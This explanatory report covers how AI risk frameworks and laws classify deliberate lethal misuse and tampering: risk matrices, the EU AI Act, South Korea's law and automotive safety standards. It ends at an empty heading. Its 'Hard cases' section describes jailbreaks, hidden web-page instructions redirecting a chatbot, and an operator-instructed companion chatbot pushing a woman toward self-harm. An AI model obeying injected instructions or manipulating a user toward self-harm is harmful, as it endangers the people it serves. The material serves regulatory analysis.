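# How AI risk frameworks classify the potential for deliberate misuse to cause death

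## What a risk classification is and what follows from it

A risk classification sorts products or activities into classes by the harm they could do, and attaches duties to each class. Engineers have long used such classifications for aircraft, weapons and industrial plant. Legislators and AI companies now apply them to artificial intelligence, where the harms they must classify include deliberate killing, in which someone uses an AI system to help kill people or interferes with a system that controls something dangerous. Depending on the class, a company may release its system freely, may have to test it and add protections first, or may have to withhold it.

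### Harm, severity, likelihood and risk

A garden swimming pool at a house where a toddler lives can illustrate the main terms. *Harm* is damage to people or to things they value, in this case the child drowning. *Severity* is how bad the harm would be if it happened, so the severity here is a death even if the child rarely goes outside. *Likelihood* is the chance that the harm happens over a stated period, such as one summer. *Risk* combines severity and likelihood. A *severity class* is a named band on a severity scale with a rule for what falls in it, such as "catastrophic" for any death. A *safeguard* is a measure that lowers the risk, such as a locked fence around the pool. *Residual risk* is the risk that remains with the safeguard in place, for example because guests may prop the gate open.

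Lawmakers and engineers largely agree that risk is the probability of harm combined with its severity. *Article 3* of the EU's AI Act defines it this way. MIL-STD-882E, the US Defense Department's standard for system safety, uses almost the same wording, as does the EU's general product safety regulation, which the European Union Agency for Railways quotes in its glossary.

They agree less about which causes of harm count. *MIL-STD-882E* (Rodriguez, 2012), a briefing on the definitions in the standard of that name, quotes the standard's definition of a "mishap". The term covers only *unintentional* death, injury or damage, so deliberate killing falls outside it. *AI Harmonics* (2025), a proposed method for assessing AI risk, uses a broader notion of severity that includes the effects of misuse as well as malfunction.

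### A risk matrix at work

Engineers usually combine the two scales in a grid called a risk matrix. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, adapted the military grid to AI. Her top severity class, Catastrophic, includes death and permanent total disability. The next class, Critical, includes incitement or radicalisation that may lead to physical or mental harm, and errors with consequences for many people. The two lower classes cover lesser injuries and errors. The five frequency classes run from Frequent (A) to Improbable (E), and each code combines a severity number with a frequency letter. The table below shows her codes with the risk level the military standard assigns to each.

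| Frequency | Catastrophic (1) | Critical (2) | Marginal (3) | Negligible (4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent (A) | 1A High | 2A High | 3A Serious | 4A Medium |
| Probable (B) | 1B High | 2B High | 3B Serious | 4B Medium |
| Occasional (C) | 1C High | 2C Serious | 3C Medium | 4C Low |
| Remote (D) | 1D Serious | 2D Medium | 3D Medium | 4D Low |
| Improbable (E) | 1E Medium | 2E Medium | 3E Medium | 4E Low |

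A hazard that could kill someone sits in the first column at every frequency. Its risk level falls from High to Medium as the event becomes rarer, but it never reaches Low. The only exception is in the military standard, which has an additional row, "Eliminated", for hazards that can no longer occur. The column covers both one death and a thousand, and in the military version it also covers a financial loss above $10 million. To distinguish one death from a thousand, a scheme must add a fatality threshold, a number of deaths at which a case moves up.

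One of Khlaaf's examples shows how a system's place in the grid can change. A calculation in a driverless car's planning software goes wrong and produces "not a number", the marker computers use for an undefined result. That value reaches the speed limit setting, the car accelerates out of control, and someone may die. Khlaaf gives this fault no code, so the figures here are illustrative. If one car in a hundred would suffer the fault during its working life, the code is 1C and the risk is High, because elsewhere in the paper Khlaaf uses "Occasional" for probabilities between one in a thousand and one in ten. The engineers then add a check that rejects any speed limit that is not a number, and a separate device that cuts the power when the car goes too fast. If these reduce the chance of a runaway car to one in ten million, the code becomes 1E and the risk Medium. Across a fleet of 10,000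 cars, the expected number of runaways falls from 100 to 0.001.

The two safeguards make a crash 100,000 times less likely, but the car stays in the first column because a crash would be as deadly as before. *SIL Allocation for Mitigation Safety Functions* (2025), a paper on safety engineering, distinguishes preventive functions, which lower the probability of an accident, from mitigation functions, which lower the severity of its consequences. A pool fence is preventive, while an alarm that alerts a parent when a child falls in is mitigation, because the child still falls in but may survive.

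Even good mitigation often doesn't change the severity class. The military rule for Catastrophic covers any mishap that *could* result in death, and an airbag makes death in a car crash less likely but not impossible. To lower the car's severity class, its makers would have to make it unable to kill anyone, perhaps by restricting it to walking pace in an empty warehouse, which would make it a different product.

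### Where the grid is weak

The codes are less exact than they look, because they depend on how far the assessor traces the consequences of a failure. The one worked entry in Khlaaf's template is for a skin-cancer classifier that misses cancers on darker skin. It lists the effect as a false negative and gives the code 2B (Critical, Probable). An undetected skin cancer can kill, so an assessor who recorded death as the effect would have written 1B. Both codes have the level High, but at lower frequencies the choice of severity category would change the level.

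Likelihood is even harder to estimate. Khlaaf leaves this outside the scope of her paper and calls the probability of failure in AI systems an open problem, because a machine-learning model's design determines how it learns but not what it learns. For deliberate killing, it is also unknown how many people want to do it and would try.

*Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable* (2026) applies the same four-level method, from the same military standard, to AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks with little supervision. It uses "catastrophic" for a failure that compromises the integrity of the overall process, even if nobody is hurt. Readers therefore can't tell whether "catastrophic" in an AI document refers to deaths without knowing how the document defines it.

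### What a class sets in motion

A code matters because it has a duty attached to it. In the American military system, the risk level determines who may accept the risk. A High risk needs the signature of a top procurement executive, a Serious risk goes to the program executive office, and a program manager can accept a Medium or Low risk. In the example above, the two safeguards would have moved the decision about the car from the procurement executive to the program manager.

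The same standard shows how classifying a risk can lead people to stop working on it too early. Its previous edition used the term "residual mishap risk" for what remained after all mitigation, but the 2012 edition dropped it. Rodriguez explains that the term required acceptance at only one point and encouraged teams to "close" a hazard and stop looking for further reductions. The 2012 edition has an initial risk, a target risk and a separate risk for each event, such as a test or a fielding, that exposes people to the hazard. Khlaaf likewise has assessors recalculate the risk code after each set of mitigations. Residual risk is still a useful term elsewhere, as long as nobody treats it as a final figure.

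### Classifying a system by its use

AI risk classifications fall into two groups, and the EU's AI Act uses both. It regulates AI systems by the risks they pose and general-purpose models by their capabilities, according to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026).

The first family of frameworks classifies a system by the job it does. Smuha, in *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council of June 13, 2024*, calls the Act product safety legislation at heart, and the older product standards work the same way. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview describes four levels. The top level covers nine banned practices, such as social scoring. The second covers high-risk uses, including AI safety components in transport and in robot-assisted surgery. Limited-risk uses must meet transparency requirements, and the remaining uses are largely unregulated by the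 Act. Most applications fall near the bottom of this scale. *Risk levels*, from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, gives spam filters, customer service chatbots and computer games as examples.

The provider, meaning the company that develops a system or markets it under its own name, makes the initial classification. It starts with the intended purpose, which is the use stated in its instructions, marketing and technical documents. The European Commission's *General principles for classification of high-risk AI systems* sets out the next steps in order. The provider checks whether the system is a regulated product or a safety component of one. It then checks whether the intended purpose is on a list of sensitive uses in an annex to the Act, and finally whether an exemption applies.

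An AI system in a regulated product is high-risk only if other EU law requires a third party to assess the product before sale. Providers have more discretion over the listed uses. Under the European Commission's text of *Article 6*, as adopted in 2024, a provider that thinks a listed system is not high-risk must document its reasons before sale, register the system, and show the authorities its reasoning on request.

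The provider of a high-risk system must demonstrate that the system meets requirements on data, human oversight, robustness and cybersecurity. *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act* adds that providers must anticipate reasonably foreseeable misuse. If a system causes even one death, the event is a "serious incident" under the Act. An amending law has postponed the high-risk rules until 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* reports that this law has been in force since 27 July 2026.

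Because this method classifies a system by its provider's intended purpose, it gives little weight to deliberate lethal misuse. A surgical robot falls into a high class because its failure could kill a patient. A customer service chatbot falls into a low one because its provider sells it to answer customers, and it stays there even if a clever user could get instructions for a poison out of it.

### Classifying a model by its capabilities

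The second family exists because some AI has no single purpose. A *general-purpose model* can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and other companies can build it into many products. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the model from the system around it. For example, GPT-5 is a model, and ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat interface, filters and web access. *Frontier* models are the most capable general-purpose models of their time, and a *frontier developer* is a company that trains them.

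This kind of classification is based on what a model can do, regardless of who uses it or why. It usually relies on capability thresholds, which describe abilities that put a model in a higher class. Some governments also use the amount of training computation as a first filter. Much of the practice dates from the AI Seoul Summit of May 2024. Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025) report in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* that 16 companies promised there to define the thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated. Bengio and colleagues count twelve companies that published or updated frameworks of this kind in 2025. They add that most such measures remain voluntary, but that a few jurisdictions have begun to write some into law. California is one of these jurisdictions.

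The developer runs or commissions the tests and assigns the class itself. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models, a tool for complying with the AI Act, governs how responsibility for risk is divided within the company. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) lists four responsibilities that a provider must allocate: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and giving assurance. Dividing them makes sense because a team that wants to release a model has a reason to find it safe.

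A higher class can mean more tests, stronger safeguards, reports to a regulator, delay, or no release. The second draft of the EU code asked developers to state the conditions under which they would not proceed with development or deployment. The most common result so far seems to be release with extra safeguards. In 2025, several companies added safeguards to models they released, without having to show that anyone would die, because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons.

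Khlaaf objected to this whole approach before most of the frameworks existed. She argued that assessing a general-purpose model without a defined field of use is intractable because the model has too many applications, and so too many risks. Aviation authorities, for the same reason, certify a particular aircraft design under particular conditions, never "vehicles" in general. She wanted a separate assessment for each application. That works well for the car and the surgical robot but badly for misuse, because someone planning a poisoning won't submit that use for assessment. On the other side, Raman and colleagues concede that capability is an imperfect proxy for risk.

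A capability class can also leave severity vague. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) examined one framework whose critical levels mark a heightened risk of "severe harm", and found no definition of severe harm and no probabilities. It scored the framework 0% on stating its risk tolerance in numbers. The Act's threshold for general-purpose models has a different problem, because it defines "high-impact capabilities" as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. Read literally, the threshold rises as the most advanced models improve, so an older model could fall below it while remaining just as useful to someone who wants to kill.

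### The questions for lethal misuse

Suppose a developer's tests suggest that a new model might help someone poison people. Before assigning a risk class, assessors must decide whether to count deliberate crimes or only accidents and the kinds of misuse a provider should expect. If the system controls a machine, they must also ask whether an attacker could use the machine itself to harm people. They then need to decide how many deaths make a case severe, and whether to judge this by the typical event, the worst plausible one or the worst imaginable one. Because the poisoner might have managed with a library and a search engine, they must also decide how much of the harm has to come from the AI. Some assessors will prefer to classify the model's ability alone, while others will want to estimate expected deaths, which requires a probability that nobody has measured. Both approaches require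 deciding what evidence to use, such as tests, trials, expert judgement or past incidents, and, when it is inconclusive, who bears the burden of proof and how much certainty is required.

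## Accident, foreseeable misuse and malicious misuse

An AI system can contribute to a death in four ways, and risk frameworks differ in which ones they count. A *malfunction* is a failure in ordinary use, when nobody intends harm. *Reasonably foreseeable misuse* is use outside the intended purpose that one can expect from ordinary human behaviour or from interaction with other systems. *Malicious misuse* is use by someone who intends to cause harm. *Tampering* is an attack, usually by someone other than the rightful user, that makes the system behave harmfully. A grocery delivery robot that travels on pavements could kill someone in any of these ways.

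| Route | Who intends harm | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Malfunction | Nobody | The robot's camera software misses a pedestrian, and the robot knocks her into traffic |
| Reasonably foreseeable misuse | Nobody | Children ride on the robot, it tips at a kerb and one of them falls under a car |
| Malicious misuse | Someone with rightful access | An employee uses the company's remote control to drive the robot at a cyclist |
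| Tampering | Usually an outsider | A hacker takes over the remote control and drives the robot at a cyclist |

An employee and a hacker could make a robot cause the same collision, but the company would need a different safeguard against each. It could stop the employee by limiting what staff can make the robot do, but it would have to secure the robot's connection to keep the hacker out.

Intent also changes how likely a failure is to cause harm. A camera that misses one pedestrian in a million will do so more or less at random, and mostly where little harm follows, but someone who wants to kill will choose to cause that failure on a busy road.

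### Hard cases

If someone asks a chatbot to help plan an attack on a crowd and it helps, this is malicious misuse, even though the chatbot did what its user asked. The same label applies if the developer had trained the chatbot to refuse and the user got past the refusal by disguising the request, which developers call a *jailbreak*. Malicious misuse is a better label for this case than malfunction (because the refusal failed) or tampering (because the user attacked a safeguard), since the user had rightful access and the harm comes from what he does with the answers. The failed refusal may explain how he got those answers, but it doesn't make the harm an accident.

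If an outsider hid instructions in a web page, and a chatbot reading that page for an innocent user then gave the user dangerous directions, the case would be tampering. Someone who downloads a model and retrains it to stop refusing requests is harder to classify, because he alters the system. But he alters his own copy and uses it himself, so he belongs with the malicious users.

A death caused by following a chatbot's advice can involve both a malfunction and foreseeable misuse. Suppose a man asks a chatbot whether he can take two medicines together, gets a wrong answer, and dies as a result. The wrong answer is a malfunction. If the provider sells the chatbot for drafting emails, the death also involves foreseeable misuse, because people predictably ask chatbots about their health. An assessor who must pick one label may overlook a remedy, since "malfunction" suggests making the answers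 more accurate and "misuse" suggests having the chatbot decline medical questions.

The last case involves an *operator*, a person or company that sets up a chatbot for others and writes its standing instructions. The operator instructs a companion chatbot to isolate a particular woman and push her towards self-harm. The operator is the malicious user, even though the woman is the one typing and the operator never appears in the conversation. This isn't tampering, because the operator is entitled to write the instructions. It isn't an accident either, even though the final act is the woman's own, because the operator intended the result. If the chatbot had started encouraging self-harm without anyone instructing it to, the same messages would have been a malfunction.

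### When a crime is foreseeable

The line between foreseeable and malicious misuse is the least stable one, because crimes are foreseeable too. Article 3(13) of the EU's AI Act defines reasonably foreseeable misuse as use that departs from the intended purpose but may result from reasonably foreseeable human behaviour or interaction with other systems. This definition doesn't exclude criminal behaviour. However, a recital (an explanatory paragraph at the front of the Act) refers to "readily predictable human behaviour", a phrase from older product law, where the typical examples are carelessness and children at play.

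A recent change supports the wider reading. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, bans certain AI systems that generate sexual images of real people without their consent. Whether the ban covers a system depends partly on safeguards that take "reasonably foreseeable misuse" into account, and a recital extends this to users who foreseeably get around the safeguards. Such users often act maliciously, so EU lawmakers have used the phrase at least once for deliberate abuse, although a court could still read it more narrowly in the rules on high-risk systems.

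Keeping the two terms apart remains useful. A warning label may stop a careless user and will do nothing about a murderer.

### How the AI Act classifies products

The Act classifies AI systems as high-risk under two rules. Article 6(1) covers regulated products and their safety components, and Article 6(2) covers listed sensitive uses. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (19 May 2026) give the most detailed account of both.

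The product laws that can require an outside assessment cover machinery, toys, lifts, medical devices, cars, aircraft, gas appliances and other products. Some of these laws let a manufacturer skip the outside assessment if it follows official technical standards, but the European Commission holds that doing so does not change a high-risk classification.

The term "safety component" causes most of the difficulty. A component can qualify under either of two tests. It passes the *function test* if the provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, as with a camera system that stops a factory robot when a person comes near. Under the *failure test*, a component qualifies if its failure would endanger anyone, whatever the provider intended.

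The European Commission illustrates the failure test with household gas appliances. An AI system that tunes combustion to save energy is a safety component, even though it has no safety function, if the appliance's design means that a fault in the AI could lead to carbon monoxide, fire or an explosion. An AI system that only schedules the heating around a family's habits is not a safety component, because a fault could at worst cause a cold house or a large bill. Lane assistance in a car can qualify even if the provider markets it as a comfort feature, because an unexpected turn of the wheel could cause a collision.

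In the draft, "failure" includes false alarms, missed detections, loss of function, delays, and performance that drifts over time. The danger must be more than a theoretical possibility, but the draft sets no probability threshold.

EU lawmakers rewrote the definition of "safety component" in July. According to the amending law, providers could not tell from the old definition whether their systems qualified, and the high-risk class might have grown beyond what the risks justified. Under a new Article 6(1a), systems used solely for convenience, efficiency, user assistance or similar non-safety purposes are not safety components. Article 6(1b) makes an exception for any whose failure would endanger health and safety.

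The failure test is designed to cover malfunction, but it also indirectly covers much tampering. Car steering software that could kill someone if it failed can meet the test whether the more likely cause is a programming error or a hacker. The Commission lists external influences among the causes of failure, although its example is an unforeseen data format, not an attack.

Malicious misuse is different because it often involves no failure. A chatbot is still functioning when it gives a poisoner accurate instructions. Even if not refusing counts as a fault, the failure test applies only within regulated products, and an ordinary chatbot isn't one.

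### The list of sensitive uses

The list rule depends even more on the provider's stated aims. Annex III of the Act names eight areas, including employment, education, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, and lists specific uses under each. For this rule, the European Commission calls the intended purpose "the only relevant determinant". If the intended purpose includes a listed use, the system is high-risk unless an exemption applies, for instance because it only performs a narrow procedural task. Having a human check the output doesn't lower the system's risk class.

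Article 3(12) takes a system's intended purpose, including the context and conditions of use, from the provider's own documents. The provider therefore writes most of the evidence used to classify its system, subject to supervision by national authorities.

The Act lists most uses because they can damage people's rights or prospects. Critical infrastructure is the clearest exception. The Act lists it because a failure could endanger lives on a large scale. This category covers safety components in road traffic, digital infrastructure and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity.

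Deliberate attacks get little weight even in the high-risk class for infrastructure. According to the European Commission, components designed solely to prevent damage by third parties, or used only for cybersecurity, should not count as safety components. For example, an AI system that detects unauthorised access to a drinking-water network's computers falls outside the class, although an AI pressure sensor in the same network can be high-risk. To be high-risk, a system must also be meant for an organisation that a member state has formally identified as critical.

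The two rules treat cybersecurity differently. For regulated products, the European Commission accepts that a cybersecurity component may be a safety component if its failure could endanger people. An intrusion detector could therefore qualify in a lift but not in a waterworks, even though an intruder might harm far more people there. Part of this difference comes from the Act itself, because a recital excludes purely cybersecurity components in infrastructure. The rest comes from the May draft, which limits infrastructure safety components to those with a direct protective function. That limit may not last, because Article 6(1b), which lawmakers adopted after the draft, counts any system whose failure would endanger health and safety, apparently for the whole Act.

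### Duties that apply after classification

The Act's main duties on misuse and attack apply to systems already classified as high-risk. Article 9 requires the provider to manage risks throughout the system's life. The provider must estimate the risks from intended use and from reasonably foreseeable misuse, and reduce the residual risk to a level it judges acceptable. The duty covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design, development or technical information. The clause requiring measures against the risks identified in intended use doesn't refer to the separate clause on misuse. A provider might therefore argue that it must assess foreseeable misuse but need not do much about it, although the requirement to make the overall residual risk acceptable weighs against that reading.

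Article 15 requires high-risk systems to resist tampering by unauthorised third parties who exploit weaknesses to change the systems' use, outputs or performance. It gives corrupted training data and inputs crafted to cause mistakes as examples. A customer with a valid account who asks for help with a murder is not an unauthorised third party in any obvious sense, so Article 15 gives little protection against malicious misuse.

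The delivery robot probably counts as machinery, in which case these duties would not apply to it directly. In July the European Union moved machinery to the part of the Act's product list where sector laws govern high-risk systems instead of the Act's own requirements. The Commission must now add matching requirements to the machinery law, to apply by 2 August 2028. If these match the Act's, the maker will have to secure the robot against hijacking under the machinery law.

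Providers must consider how people might misuse or attack a system only after it has been classified as high-risk. The potential for misuse, even lethal misuse, cannot normally put a system in that class.

### Lethal if misused, but not high-risk

A small company might sell software that predicts which industrial chemicals are toxic, so that manufacturers can avoid them. Someone planning a poisoning could instead use it to find the most toxic ones. The software would still not be high-risk under the EU AI Act, because it isn't part of a regulated product and chemistry is not among the eight areas in Annex III.

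Under the European Commission's draft, whether a general chatbot is high-risk depends on how its provider describes it. A provider that presents a system as broadly applicable and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses will be deemed to intend them, especially where those uses are feasible and reasonably foreseeable given what the system can do. Excluding them in the terms of service may not be enough. If the provider's examples or advertising in effect promote a high-risk use, the system is high-risk despite the disclaimer. Any limits must be clear and consistent across all the provider's materials.

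The rule prevents a company from evading high-risk classification by advertising a chatbot for screening job applicants while forbidding that use in the small print. But the "high-risk uses" it covers are the listed ones, such as hiring and credit scoring, and planning a poisoning isn't on the list. Two chatbots built on the same model could therefore be classified differently even if they were equally able to help a poisoner. If one company marketed its chatbot for any task and another clearly limited its own to writing advertisements, only the first chatbot would be high-risk under the draft, because an employer might use it to sort CVs. Its provider would then have to consider foreseeable misuse under Article 9, and the other provider would not.

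People who change a system's purpose can take on a provider's duties. An employer that turns an ordinary chatbot into a tool for screening job applicants becomes the provider of a high-risk system. But a criminal who turns the chatbot into a tool for planning a poisoning does not, because that purpose isn't listed as high-risk. His conduct falls under criminal law, which is usually enforced after the crime.

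A different part of the Act, Article 5, is relevant to the operator who drives a victim to self-harm. It bans AI systems that use manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour in ways that cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. The ban covers using such a system as well as selling it, and it applies even if nobody intended the manipulation to have this effect. The original bans have applied since 2 February 2025, according to the European Parliament's timeline. An operator running the chatbot as a business would therefore be breaking the Act, whatever the chatbot's intended purpose. It is less certain that a private abuser would be, because the Act exempts people from a user's duties when they use AI for purely personal, non-professional activity.

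### The status of the draft guidelines

The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. No final version seems to have appeared by early December 2026, and the European Commission still describes the May text as a draft on its website. According to *Guidelines on how to comply with high risk AI finally published*, by the law firm Slaughter and May, the consultation closed on 23 June and there is no formal timetable for adoption, although the plan is to finish before the rules take effect. Related documents are also unfinished. Uuk (2026) reported in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* on 24 November that the Commission was still seeking comments on a template for assessing how high-risk systems affect fundamental rights.

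The European Union postponed its high-risk rules from 2 August 2026 to December 2027 for listed uses, and from 2 August 2027 to August 2028 for products, which leaves more time to settle these matters. It said it did so because the technical standards and national authorities were not ready in time. The European Parliament notes that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and that only one standard, on quality management, had appeared by October 2026.

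Articles 9 and 15 do not apply until the new dates, and even then they will not cover many older systems. If a company has lawfully sold at least one unit of a model before the relevant cut-off date, it can generally keep selling that model without meeting the new requirements, as long as it does not change the design. Systems meant for public authorities have a separate deadline in 2030.

### South Korea's version

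South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, also classifies AI by use. It defines *high-impact AI* as systems used in a listed area that may seriously affect or endanger human life, physical safety or basic rights. The areas include energy, drinking water, healthcare, nuclear facilities, transport, hiring and lending. A company must check in advance whether its system qualifies and can ask the science ministry to confirm. The EU leaves the initial decision to the provider, so companies can get an official view earlier under the Korean procedure.

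The Korean definition refers to the area in which the AI is used rather than to a formal intended purpose set by the provider. In principle that gives actual use more weight, but it doesn't help much with malicious misuse because a system must meet both conditions. A chatbot that could help a poisoner may well endanger life, but poisoning is not a listed area, so this risk doesn't make the chatbot high-impact. Like the EU, South Korea has separate duties for the largest models, which it identifies by the amount of computation used to train them.

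### The case for intended purpose

Supporters of classification by intended purpose argue that it provides legal certainty. A company needs to know its duties before it sells a product, and it knows what it designed the product for but not every use that future buyers will find. Businesses have pressed hard for this certainty. IAPP's *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays* reports that more than 110 EU-based businesses lobbied for a two-year pause, largely because guidance and standards were missing. A senior Commission official also defended the delay as a way to provide certainty.

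They also point out that almost anything can be misused. A killer could use a kitchen knife, a car or a chemistry textbook. Suppose companies launch 1,000 AI products in a year, 950 of which could play some part in a killing, and the authorities can examine only 50. A class for "products someone could misuse to kill" would include all 950, so the authorities would still need another way to choose which 50 to examine.

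This is a good argument against counting every conceivable misuse, but a weaker one against counting only systems that would help a killer substantially more than the tools already available, because most of the 950 would fail that test. Applying the test would be harder than reading a user manual, and companies would lose some certainty.

The EU doesn't classify AI systems purely by what providers say they intend. Its failure test, which applies when a system could kill by failing, depends on how the system behaves, and the European Commission notes that the provider has less control over this test than over the function test. The Commission's rule on terms of service also lets foreseeable uses affect the class of a general-purpose system when its advertising contradicts those terms.

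### The case against it

Critics can argue that if a framework counts a carbon monoxide leak that no provider intended, it is hard to see why it should exclude a predictable poisoning. Both can kill, and the provider may have been equally able to foresee either one. A provider's statement of purpose helps an assessor predict the behavior of careful customers, who mostly follow it, and of careless ones, who depart from it in familiar ways. It is almost no help in predicting what people who want to kill will do, since they have no reason to respect it.

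Risk classes are used to decide which precautions to take in advance, so they can account for criminal misuse even if the criminal, and not the provider, is to blame for it. Article 15 already requires providers to guard against one kind of criminal, hackers.

A stronger reply is that the Act deals with dangerous abilities in its rules for general-purpose models. Those rules are also further along. Uuk reports that by November 2026 the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about recent safety incidents, a year before any high-risk duty applies. The reply answers much of the objection for chatbots built on the most capable models, but none of it for the toxicity software, which is too specialised to be a general-purpose model and has no listed use.

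The European Union's July ban on sexual images shows that lawmakers can write misuse into a legal category. For systems not built to make such images, the ban prohibits sale if the system's design or abilities make them a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome without significant technical modification, and the system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards. A rule for lethal misuse could use the same structure. Unlike a class based on intended purpose, it would give providers a reason to add safeguards.

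Sexual images are easier to ban than help with killing. A system, or a person checking it, can usually recognise a forbidden image, even if consent is sometimes in doubt. An explanation of why a pesticide is poisonous looks the same whether a farmer, a student or a murderer asked for it. Lawmakers would have to limit a rule on lethal help to help that has few innocent uses, and someone would have to list what it covers without teaching people how to kill. The image ban has also applied only since 2 December 2026, so nobody yet knows how well its test works in practice.

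Intended purpose still seems a sensible basis for classifying the risk of accidents, particularly alongside the failure test. It is a poor basis for classifying the risk of malicious misuse. The objection that everything can be misused doesn't justify using it, because some systems would help a killer much more than others.

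## Tampering with systems that can physically kill

The EU AI Act uses a test designed for failures, which covers tampering mostly as a side effect. Makers of cars, medical devices and industrial machines rate deliberate attacks directly, and more of these products now contain AI that steers, delivers doses or moves heavy objects. The manufacturers mostly use the same severity scales for attacks as for accidents, but they estimate how hard an attack would be instead of how often a fault occurs.

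### How carmakers rate a fault

ISO 26262 is the international standard for malfunctions in the electrical and electronic systems of road vehicles. Under its second edition, from 2018, an assessor rates each dangerous event on three scales. Automotive IQ's *Car safety* gives the four severity classes:

| Class | Injury |
|---|---|
| S0 | None |
| S1 | Light to moderate |
| S2 | Severe to life-threatening, survival probable |
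| S3 | Life-threatening with survival uncertain, or fatal |

*Exposure* (E0 to E4) is how often the car is in a situation where the fault would be dangerous. *Controllability* (C0 to C3) is how easily the driver or others nearby could avoid the harm, with C3 the hardest. The three ratings determine an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL) from A to D, where D has the strictest development and testing requirements. EE World Online's *What are ASILs and how do they work* gives the extreme case, in which S3, E4 and C3 produce ASIL D. If none of the ratings is zero, adding the three numbers reproduces the whole ASIL table: 10 is D, 9 is C, 8 is B, 7 is A, and anything lower needs only ordinary quality management.

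A software fault that makes a lane-keeping system turn the wheel sharply could kill at motorway speed (S3). People drive on motorways all the time (E4), and the driver has almost no time to react (C3), so the steering software needs ASIL D. If the fault were dangerous only on icy mountain roads, exposure might be E2 and the level would fall to ASIL B. S3 applies whether the fault could kill one person or thirty, so the standard sets no threshold for the number of deaths.

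### Why failure rates don't describe an attacker

Other industries use explicit failure rates. According to Electronic Design's *Understanding ISO 26262 ASILs*, the general industrial standard IEC 61508 requires software certified to level 3 for continuous operation to have a probability of dangerous failure below one in 10 million per hour. If 10,000 machines ran continuously at that limit, together they would have about nine dangerous failures a year, spread across different places and dates.

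An attacker who found a flaw in their shared software could make all 10,000 fail on the same night. It's also possible that nobody would ever look for the flaw, and none would fail. A yearly average describes neither outcome. Exposure is just as unreliable, because an attacker who needs an icy road can wait for one.

The US Food and Drug Administration's guidance *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026) rules out quantifying the likelihood of an incident from historical data or modelling. It recommends instead assessing *exploitability*, the ability to exploit weaknesses in a device or system.

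Engineers can investigate how difficult a product is to attack by hiring someone to break into it and recording how long it took and what knowledge and equipment it required. But a feasibility rating doesn't show how likely an attack is, because it leaves out how many people want to kill. Cutting a car's brake line, for example, takes little skill, yet few people do it.

### The car industry's attack analysis

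ISO/SAE 21434 is the car industry's cybersecurity standard. *Security Risk Analysis Methodologies for Automotive Systems* (2023), a survey of the field, dates the work on it from 2016 and its release to August 2021. A United Nations regulation, R155, also requires carmakers to manage cybersecurity risk in the countries that apply it. The core of the standard is a *threat analysis and risk assessment*. For the lane-keeping system, it would run as follows:

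1. The assessor identifies what needs protection, here the integrity of the steering commands.
2. She describes the damage if that protection fails: the car swerves into oncoming traffic.
3. She rates the impact as Severe, Major, Moderate or Negligible. The standard covers safety, financial, operational and privacy impacts, and takes the safety rating from ISO 26262's severity classes. A possible death is S3, and therefore Severe.
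4. She describes the threat, which is that someone forges steering commands.
5. She traces the attack paths. One runs through the car's internet connection and another through the socket that garages use for diagnostics.
6. She rates the feasibility of each path as High, Medium, Low or Very low.
7. She combines impact and feasibility into a risk value from 1 to 5.
8. The company decides whether to remove the risk, reduce it, share it or accept it.

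As the survey notes, engineers can reuse the attack paths as test cases.

For the sixth step, an annex to the standard offers a points system with five factors. More points mean a harder attack.

| Factor | Points, from easiest to hardest |
|---|---|
| Time needed | Up to a day 0, a week 1, a month 4, six months 17, longer 19 |
| Expertise | Layperson 0, proficient 3, expert 6, several experts 8 |
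| Knowledge of the product | Public 0, restricted 3, confidential 7, strictly confidential 11 |
| Access | Unlimited 0, easy 1, moderate 4, difficult 10 |
| Equipment | Standard 0, specialised 4, custom-built 7, several custom-built items 9 |

A total of 13 or less means High feasibility, 14 to 19 Medium, 20 to 24 Low, and 25 or more Very low. Expertise here means general skill, separate from knowledge of the particular product. Ansys' *Risk Graph* quotes a similar definition from HEAVENS, an earlier automotive method, where expertise covers generic knowledge of the underlying principles, the product type or the attack methods.

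Suppose the internet attack would need an expert working for up to six months (17 + 6 points) and some restricted documents (3), but no special access or equipment. Its total would be 26 points, which makes its feasibility Very low. An attack through the diagnostic socket might need an expert for a week (1 + 6), the same documents (3), difficult access to the car (10) and specialised equipment (4). Its total would be 24, which makes its feasibility Low. If the assessor uses the easier path to rate the whole threat, feasibility is Low. In the standard's example matrix, a Severe impact gives a risk value of 2, 3, 4 or 5 as feasibility rises from Very low to High, so forged steering commands get a 3.

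The points, the cut-offs and the matrix are only illustrative. The standard fixes the four impact ratings, the four feasibility ratings and the risk scale from 1 to 5, but lets companies choose how to assign the ratings and turn them into a risk value. Another example in the same annex rates feasibility by the attacker's position alone, so any attack possible over a network is High. The internet attack gets a risk value of 5 by that method and 2 by the points method, and the number alone doesn't show which method was used.

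The diagnostic socket gives access to one car at a time, while a flaw in the internet connection might give access to every car with the same software. Both are rated Severe because the safety scale measures how badly someone could be hurt, not how many cars an attacker could reach.

### Medical devices

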